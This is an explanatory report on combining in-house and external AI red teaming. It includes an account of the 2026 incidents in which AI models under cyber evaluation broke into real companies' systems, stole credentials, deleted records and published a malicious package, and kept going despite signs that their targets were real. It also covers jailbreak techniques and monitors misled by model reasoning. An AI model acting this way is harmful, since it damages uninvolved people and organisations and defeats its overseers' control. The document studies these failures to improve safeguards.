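# Combining internal staff and outside specialists in AI red teaming

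## What a mixed red team is and why organisations build one

Red teaming an AI system means attacking or probing it to find harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or security weaknesses before others do. A tester might try to persuade a chatbot to drop its refusal to help with a poison, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them. Unlike someone running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, a red teamer chooses each move based on the result of the last one.

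*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to United States wargames in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, which is why the team was called red. Computer security specialists adopted the term for people who break into an organisation's systems to test them, and AI developers took it from them. AI developers use it more broadly, because they count a hateful answer to an innocent question as a failure, as well as security breaches such as a stolen password.

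A mixed red team has a *core team* and one or more *outside specialists*. The core team is the organisation's permanent red-team staff. An outside specialist is a person or firm, not employed by the organisation, that does part of the red teaming. Outside specialists work in *engagements*, which are agreed pieces of work with a scope, dates and deliverables. The most important deliverable is the *finding*, a documented failure of the tested system with the evidence needed to reproduce it.

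Google's AI Red Team is an example of a core team, and an outsider could take few of the steps in its exercises. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes exercises that start by imagining an attacker's identity, abilities and goal. The team then works out a route to that goal. If the route runs through ordinary corporate systems, Google's older security red team can help the AI Red Team get into position. Under strict rules, testers may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone or touch real customer data, and they log everything they do so that the defenders can later check the log against what they noticed.

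### What organisations get from outside

Individual experts supply knowledge that no small staff could hold. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how OpenAI brought in outside experts in early 2022 to test DALL·E 2, an image generator. The company consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that most of them came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms.

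Later that year OpenAI set out to make the arrangement permanent. Until 1 December 2023 it took applications for a Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts in fields from chemistry and law to child safety. It could call on them at any stage of a model's development instead of recruiting new experts before each launch. OpenAI promised pay for project work, under a non-disclosure agreement, and told applicants that even five hours a year would be useful. Such a pool adds far more to a team's range of expertise than to its working time. A hypothetical pool of 100 members giving ten hours each would supply 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of what one full-time employee works.

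Some firms supply the *test environment*, which is the machines, network settings, software and instructions in which testers run a model. A test of hacking ability, for example, needs systems for the model to attack. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran three sets of hacking tasks on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026. A system card is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular reported that its environments had no public internet access. It is also the contractor at the centre of the 2026 failure in which models from several AI companies reached real systems.

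Other firms supply attacks, such as the 1,810 that Gray Swan tried on Astra, which all hid instructions in material that an agent might read while working. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer wants an independent evaluator's judgement as well as its labour. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested Astra in 2026 as a *pre-release model*, meaning a model that testers see before public launch, sometimes without the safeguards that ship with the product. One version SecureBio received would not refuse dangerous biology requests, so SecureBio could measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed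 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a decline that a developer keen to advertise the improved refusals might have played down.

Government institutes do similar work without a commercial stake in the result. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how far Astra can control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a monitor can read for signs of trouble. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on US CAISI's biology tests.

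Competitions and bounties draw in people organisations would not have thought to hire. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for each valid flaw. Anthropic's Transparency Hub page, updated in July 2026, lists bounties that Anthropic runs through the company HackerOne, including some for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

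An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside the company for a period with access to internal systems or staff. Outside evaluators don't usually work this way. At Anthropic, as of July 2026, they connect through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, while internal evaluations run on the company's own infrastructure. An embedded assessor could in principle read internal logs and question engineers, but how much of this they may do depends on the contract.

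### Who the testers are

These people work on very unequal terms. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees usually have job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, or to raise concerns publicly without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. They write that outside experts often receive credits, contacts or prestige instead of money, though OpenAI's network promised pay. In early work at Anthropic, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and then judged the results themselves. Developers also send work to data vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections.

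Red teaming can harm testers psychologically, because a good tester has to think like a trafficker or a terrorist and then read the model's responses. Employers sometimes offer counselling, while volunteers and crowdworkers get whatever the organisers choose to provide. Gillespie and colleagues warn against concluding that an event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Their essay draws on their earlier studies of AI labour and a comparison with social media moderation, and all four worked at Microsoft, which has its own red teams. The essay describes the existing arrangements well but does not show how common each one is.

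### Why mix, and what each side costs

Staff know how the system fits together, can see parts of it that customers can't, and can get faults fixed. In Astra's testing, OpenAI's internal red teamers could often read the model's chain of thought and the company's safeguard policies, and their automated searches found new jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) that got the model to help write software exploits. Four private red-teaming firms, which had less access, found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have tested at different times and against different standards, but it fits OpenAI's explanation that privileged access makes jailbreaks easier to find.

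Members of a staff team tend to resemble one another and share an employer, a weakness that hiring a few more engineers would not fix. Gillespie and colleagues observe that employee testers may have little training in languages, history or law, and that companies neither ask for such knowledge nor reward it. They add that social media companies that began by letting their own engineers judge harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

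Outside specialists bring what internal staff lack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes external testers who got sexual images out of DALL·E with "visual synonyms", requests for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI's staff then strengthened its defences before launch.

Organisations also hope to gain credibility, which depends on *independence*, meaning the outside specialist's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from the organisation under test. A developer that picks the testers, sets their scope and decides what to publish gives them only part of that independence. Yet UK AISI's contribution to the Astra card reports that the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and was missing up to 80% of the summaries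 of the model's reasoning on long simulated cyberattacks. Publishing such unflattering facts gives readers more reason to trust the card.

Using outside testers also has drawbacks. Ahmad and colleagues say this kind of testing takes a lot of money and staff time, and concede that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. Testers with early access to a model may gain an unfair lead in their own research or business. Every extra person who learns a working attack also adds to the risk from an *information hazard*, knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread.

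If a supplier does a job well for years, staff may never learn to do it. *Over-reliance* means that the organisation cannot do the work, judge it or replace the supplier within the time it has. Organisations can guard against this through *knowledge transfer*, in which staff learn to do what the outside specialist did, and *retained functions*, which are tasks the organisation decides its own staff must always be able to do.

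### How OpenAI designed a campaign in 2024

Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps OpenAI used to plan external red teaming at the end of 2024. They use "campaign" to mean one scoped effort, possibly involving many testers, to test a particular model, system or issue.

Planning starts with choosing the group's members. Staff list their open questions about the model and sketch threat models, which are structured guesses about who might cause what harm to whom. Staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The right members depend on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power; for DALL·E 3, which makes pictures, it focused more on misleading images and bias. Planners also consider age, gender, education, location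 and languages spoken. Where a reliable benchmark already covers a subject, they may not need human testers for it.

The next decision is which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release, no safeguards | Early raw capabilities, in time to influence later training | How the finished product behaves; the model is also harder to use and needs its own engineering support |
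| Pre-release, some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added | The safety of the product as launched |
| Pre-release, safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the outer defences hold too | Enforcement and detection that start only at launch |
| Released product | How the complete set of defences performs | The chance to find a fault before users do |

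If testing starts too early, a later version may make the results obsolete, but testing late leaves less time to fix problems. OpenAI could therefore give testers several versions during one campaign.

Testers then need instructions and access to the model. The instructions may describe the model and its known limits, the existing safeguards, the priority areas and how to record results. When OpenAI was looking for unknown risks, it often left the instructions open-ended and let testers explore; for a structured test, it could set the subjects and threat models beforehand. The interface also affects how they test. An API lets testers send thousands of prompts automatically, the consumer product shows them what a real user would see, and a purpose-built feedback platform can display several answers to one prompt side by side.

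Planners have to settle the format of the report before testing begins, even though reporting comes last. A typical entry held the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation, with a category, a risk rating (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how the tester chose the rating. Staff checked each example against company policy. If no policy covered it, they had to decide whether to write one or to change the model's behaviour. They could also turn good examples into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues expected this format to need revision once models held longer conversations and used other software, because one prompt and one answer would no longer show what had gone wrong.

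### What had changed by 2026

The outside testing of Astra looks different. The testers included Irregular, Gray Swan, SecureBio and UK AISI. OpenAI also reports that four private red-teaming organisations worked on jailbreaks, but its account of that work does not name them, so the two groups may overlap. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to improve its threat models for biology. Comparing the total with the 50-odd experts of 2023 would be misleading, because one firm may send two people and another twenty.

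OpenAI's relationship with its outside testers has changed more clearly than the headcount. The four firms had worked with OpenAI across several launches and knew its policies and grading criteria, which makes them quicker but also a little less like outsiders. They combined human testers with automated methods, and their API showed them the stage at which the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary customers would not see. OpenAI asked for the full sequence of steps in each attack rather than single prompts, so that staff could reproduce each finding. Severity no longer depended on a tester's rating alone. Staff also assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak allowed, and then how much of the model's ability remained, since an attack matters less if it leaves the model too impaired to do damage.

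Automated systems now do much of the attacking in AI red teaming. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, a specialised chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Chip hours can't be converted into hours of a virologist's time, but organisations now have little reason to hire outsiders merely to produce more prompts.

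Anthropic also mixes internal and external testing, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on external red teaming and on a live bug bounty. Anthropic lists UK AISI and US CAISI among the bodies that have tested its models, and both have also tested OpenAI's. Few organisations can do this work, so it is hard for developers to avoid sharing some testers. Sharing brings the risk of a *common-mode failure*, in which one defect spoils several tests because they share a component. A single developer cannot see this risk from its own results.

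## The 2026 test-environment failure at several AI companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All four companies had used test environments from the same supplier, Irregular, whose mistake led to the failures. Only Anthropic has described finding the problem in its own records.

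The best-documented tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. They were also running with reduced safeguards.

### How the companies found out

OpenAI prompted the discovery by disclosing a different incident, in which its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular's environments already had an open route out, so models could leave without exploiting a flaw.

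Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that followed. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular, according to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed its case within days. Martin (2026) then reported, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not tell him whether any other clients were affected. Google was also affected and confirmed this in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Constantin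 also reported that Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. If that is right, Google knew for about seven weeks before the public did.

The dates for Anthropic and OpenAI below come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and those for Meta and Google from Martin and Constantin.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system; Anthropic discovers this only in August |
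| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
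| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that it was affected |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes conditions for outside testers |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident and a wider search |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

Anthropic's first search missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to decide where to look so that it could disclose quickly, and that the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

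Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, so the total remains seven runs. Recovering all the known cases is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search.

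### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage that Anthropic identified in July. In four runs of one exercise, it failed to get the flag from a fictional company, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It exploited basic weaknesses, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records in one of these runs. The model recognised in its written reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

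Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

An internal research model lost its target partway through a test because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the internet it had reached was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

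In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it. Its command to end the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software, so Irregular was not responsible for this part of the failure. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

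OpenAI describes a case much like that of Opus 4.7. Its model used a basic weakness to break into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Models from different developers may have attacked the same site. Irregular says that several of its customers' models targeted one real domain, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

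### Why the tests reached real systems

The most basic cause was an assumption about the network that nobody had verified. Anthropic calls this both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding would mean the two companies expected different network settings, while a misconfiguration would mean the machines did not match the agreed settings. Anthropic says neither company knew the connection was open, which fits a misconfiguration better. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers, so the two companies may never have compared their assumptions in enough detail.

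Checking every route to the internet before the runs began would have exposed the open connection in either case. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular instead assumed the environment was closed, and Anthropic told the models this as fact in its prompts. The prompts also did not limit where a model could search for the flag.

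The name clash explains only some of the break-ins. Irregular says it usually checks that a fictional company name doesn't match a real company or website, but the initial check missed this obscure domain. The clash gave Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model a real target that looked like the one in their instructions. It didn't contribute to Mythos 5's upload to PyPI or the two incidents that began when a model lost its target.

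Better live monitoring could have cut the incidents short. The seven Claude runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which easily misses rare events. Irregular points out that ordinary alarms go off constantly during a hacking test because the logs are full of hacking activity. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

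UK AISI's monitoring did better in a separate test that July, in which two developers' models also attacked or misused real services. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. But the evaluation had started three days earlier.

Time pressure may have contributed, though neither company names it as a cause. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, and runs thousands of simulations on at least two models in that time. A 34-hour run, the longest in Anthropic's incidents, would take up almost half of a 72-hour window. That schedule leaves little time for people to check the network beforehand or read the logs before the results are due.

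### Where the accounts differ

Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and the fourth came from another challenge. The two accounts are partly compatible if "issue" means the open connection, which several exercises could have shared. Anthropic found that the January model left the test environment by the same route as the research model. But the scenario Irregular describes, with its unlucky company name, can't account for all of Anthropic's incidents.

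The dates don't match either. Constantin places the incidents in May, in the same tests, whereas Anthropic dates one to January and another to April.

Irregular also makes the events sound milder. Its spokesperson told Martin that the events involved no escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin wrote that this was at odds with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to upload its package. Both descriptions have some basis, since the techniques were mostly simple but the model kept trying for hours. Irregular's report doesn't mention the package.

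The main public complaint about Irregular was that it would not disclose the extent of the problem. When Martin asked in August, the spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but declined to explain whether that meant faults in the environment or incidents not yet made public. Irregular's later report describes how the tests work in more detail, but it does not name customers or give the number of incidents or affected organisations.

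Irregular says these limits were needed because its audit was still going on, its customers had already described the main events, and it wanted to respect their disclosure processes. It also thinks companies should agree in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts. These are fair reasons for not naming customers or publishing their records, but they don't explain why it left out the total number of cases. Only Irregular could see the problem across all its customers, so without its total, outsiders had to add up the cases from separate announcements.

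The report is also undated. Its reference to the "past few weeks" suggests August, but Irregular says it waited for public comments from all relevant customers, and Google's confirmation did not appear until September. Either the report is from later than August or those customers did not include Google.

### From an operational failure to misalignment

Constantin argues that one badly configured environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would have been evidence of what the models can do. Anthropic took a similar view at first. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It argued that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

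In September Anthropic withdrew part of that defence. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the outputs the model had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions in the original run. The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its attack and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about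 11%, but was no less likely to go ahead with the attack. It dropped that route only when an output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack the real company. It interacted with the company's system in about 69% of reruns, but in only 23% when researchers added a notice forbidding access, and in none when they directly instructed it not to. The research model had decided to stop, which gave Anthropic some comfort in July. But when researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off only 5.5% of the time.

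Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Those rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded the setting was fake was right. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and AI graders did much of the classification. Still, the findings weakened its earlier explanation, and it conceded that removing certain alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training had been a mistake.

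Running the tests on a closed network would have prevented all four incidents, because the models could not have reached a real company. But different models behaved differently with the same open connection, so a developer that only replaced its supplier would have learned nothing about its own model's faults.

### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is adding layers of protection, expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check.

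Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and briefly paused its internal ones. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

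Outside evaluations have resumed under new conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions. They apply in full when partners run cyber evaluations with their own software or test environments. Making these commitments binding is a matter for contracts. The conditions fall into four groups.

| Area | What Anthropic asks of partners |
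|---|---|
| Isolation | Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. Allow a connection only to the model's API, keep the access keys outside, and verify the setup before every evaluation. |
| Checks before a run | Have the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. Confirm that the exercise can be solved. |
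| Scope | State in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are allowed and which are not. |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If a run goes out of scope, alert a person and end it. |

Under the condition on scope, partners should change "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the original statement would be false and give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

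Anthropic's experiments suggest that prompts won't be enough over long runs. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Its original run had lasted more than 1,800 actions.

Monitoring has a weakness too. An existing Anthropic system for reviewing transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the reviewing model to conclude that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the system flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

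A working way to give up might have helped the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6. Both lost their targets after the test had begun, so confirming beforehand that the exercise could be solved would not have helped. When researchers offered the research model a command to end the task without penalty, it always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic's four groups of conditions don't include such an option, although it would take little effort to add.

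In August, OpenAI promised its own review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles requests for internet access and learns about incidents. It also planned to bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to work on shared practices.

### Findings since October 2026

METR's independent investigation could settle some of the disagreements. Its agreement with Anthropic provides access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two can extend it. If the term began when Anthropic announced it, it would have ended in early November, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by then.

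METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, without the broader access promised for the incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the use of AI to speed up AI research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. At the end of August, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

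Irregular's promised white paper on running cyber evaluations safely does not seem to have appeared by early November either. For now, Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed rules any of the companies involved has published.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes new findings that UK AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October about UK AISI's separate July test. The institute had deliberately given models internet access in that test, and Mythos 5 had tried without success to get malicious code into a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

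This is worse than its behaviour in the reruns of the Irregular incident, where telling it plainly that the machine was real stopped the original attack. Anthropic's conditions still allow internet access in some tests if the company and its partner conclude they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. With a model like Mythos 5, the safety of those tests would depend heavily on the monitor.

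## Deciding which work staff keep and which goes outside

Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the test machines had no route to the internet, and neither checked. An organisation can easily miss such checks when it assigns work by supplier ("Irregular does hacking") instead of by task. It is safer to list the tasks, decide whether staff or a supplier should do each one, and name who is responsible for it.

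### Sorting the tasks

The entries on the list have to be small. "Biology testing", for example, combines at least five jobs: deciding which misuse matters, writing the questions, running them on the model, grading the answers and testing again after a fix. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises and provides a bank of questions that can expose missing jobs. These include which version of the model the testers will attack, how much risk is acceptable, who will put the fixes in place and how to judge whether the fixes work.

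The list should also include an open-ended search for new kinds of harm, which companies often neglect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Five questions then help to place each task.

- How often does it recur? Staff can reuse their tools on work that comes back with every release. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that it tests ChatGPT again when the product's interface changes, even if the model underneath stays the same.
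- How much does it depend on knowledge of the organisation's own systems? An outsider may need days to understand a set of safeguards that staff built themselves.
- How rare is the skill? A company may need a virologist for ten days a year.
- How sensitive is the material? The risk of a leak usually favours staff. But a biosecurity specialist may already hold the dangerous knowledge, and then moving the task in-house would spread it.
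- Does anyone need an independent result? A regulator or customer may have good reason to discount a developer's opinion of its own product.

An organization should first decide whether the work needs to be independent, because its own staff can't provide independence, however skilled they are. Sensitivity then limits who may do the work and where. The organization can trade the other three factors against one another. If the answers still conflict, the task is probably too large and should be split.

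The table shows how a hypothetical company that launches a new AI agent every few months might divide its work.

| Task | What decides it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun known jailbreaks on each new version | Frequent; uses internal tools | Staff |
| Attack the safety filters with full knowledge of their design | Depends on internal knowledge; sensitive | Staff, while an outside firm tries with a customer's access |
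| Measure whether the model helps someone make a pathogen | Rare skill; sensitive; needs an independent result | Outside specialists write and grade the test; staff control access to the model |
| Probe the agent in a language no employee speaks | Rare skill; needs little internal knowledge | Outside speakers of the language |
| Build a simulated company network for hacking tests | Rare skill; needed only at launches | An outside firm builds it; staff inspect and accept it |

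### What staff should always be able to do

Staff should keep six tasks however the other work is divided: setting the threat model, defining the scope, accepting the test environment, rating severity, retesting after fixes, and advising on release. These tasks determine what a test is for, whether it was valid, and what the organisation does about the result. An organisation that can't do them has to rely on its supplier's judgement for all three. Outside specialists may still help with any of the six.

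European banks offer a useful comparison because they have mixed staff and outside testers under detailed rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial companies to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Even when a bank's own staff carry out the attack, an outside company must study the likely attackers.

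That rule still leaves part of the threat modeling in-house. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which fills in DORA's details, the outside analysts only propose scenarios. The bank employee who leads the small team managing the test selects at least three, and the bank's management body approves the scope. An AI developer can divide the work the same way. Outsiders often know the attackers better, but staff know what the company is about to launch and must be able to see when a threat is missing.

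To accept the test environment, a named employee confirms before the first run that the machines match the agreed settings. The Irregular incidents make this the best-supported item of the six. A supplier checking its own work may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake.

Staff need to take part in rating the severity of flaws because outsiders may not know the company's policies, and a firm paid for each serious flaw has a reason to overstate severity. Staff close to a launch date are tempted to understate it, so the record should include both the outsider's rating and the company's, with the reason for any difference.

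Retesting often happens after the outside engagement has ended, and later changes to the product can undo a fix. DORA requires financial companies to have internal methods for confirming that they have fully dealt with every weakness found. Executives make the release decision, but the advice they get also has to come from people who can see all the results together. An outside biology firm may report that its test went well without knowing that the cyber tests went badly.

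The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's most significant banks, divides the work similarly. The responsibility chart in the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) has outside testers write the attack plan and the report of findings. The tested bank's team leader is responsible for the scope and the risk assessment, and the bank's team keeps "ultimate, end-to-end responsibility" for the test. This division reflects regulatory judgement, not experimental evidence that it produces better tests. Banks also test live systems, so the chart has no direct equivalent of advice on releasing a model.

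### When a firm is too small

A ten-person company selling a chatbot built on someone else's model will struggle to staff six functions. It may have nobody who can read a network configuration or grade an answer about toxins. DORA exempts microenterprises, the smallest firms, from threat-led tests. The rules for internal testers require a leader and at least two other people, all employed by the firm for the past 12 months, and many larger firms couldn't spare them.

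A company can outsource much of the red-teaming work and still make the decisions itself. An adviser can draft the threat model, the tester who found a flaw can help rate it and check the fix, and another firm can inspect the test environment. One employee still has to settle the scope, see evidence that the environment is isolated from outside networks, and tell the managers whether to launch. To get that evidence, the employee could watch the supplier try to reach an outside address from the test machine, though one attempt can't rule out every route.

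Small firms could also share the cost. DORA permits pooled tests, in which financial companies that use the same technology supplier have it tested together and one of them directs the test. AI developers that rent test environments from the same supplier could commission a joint inspection, although an error by the inspector would then affect them all.

The argument for keeping six functions in-house holds for a developer that trains its own models, but a small firm may be able to keep only three: scope, acceptance and release advice. A company that can't manage even those has no way to tell a good test from a bad one, so it would do better to narrow the product, perhaps by removing web access, than to buy a larger test.

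### Hiring or buying

For tasks that either staff or outside specialists could do, cost matters. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people, rather than buy each piece of work on the market, because buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Transaction-cost theory, which Oliver Williamson later developed, compares those costs with the costs of managing employees.

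In this theory, hiring makes most sense when the work recurs often enough to keep someone busy, when the buyer and supplier can't specify it in advance, and when the supplier must learn things that are useful to only one customer. Red teaming often meets the last two conditions. No contract can list the attacks that will succeed, so the buyer pays for days of effort or for each flaw found, and has to judge the quality afterwards. And once a supplier is the only outsider who understands a developer's safeguards, it can ask for more money at the next renewal.

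Comparing costs gives a starting point. Suppose a specialist costs $400,000 a year to employ, including salary, benefits and equipment, and an outside specialist charges $5,000 a day. At those rates, the two cost the same at 80 days of work a year.

Break-even = 400,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80 days a year

Hiring an employee is cheaper than paying outside specialists when there are more than 80 days of work a year, which is about 36% of an employee's time if they work 220 days. A fully occupied employee costs about 1,800 dollars per day of useful work, but one with only 40 days of useful work a year costs 10,000 dollars per day.

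The 80 days must be days that one person could work. If they all fall in the four weeks before a launch, one hire could cover only about 20 of them, and the company would need four people. If they are spread evenly over chemistry, hacking, law, child safety and a foreign language, each field needs 16 days, and no single hire could cover all five.

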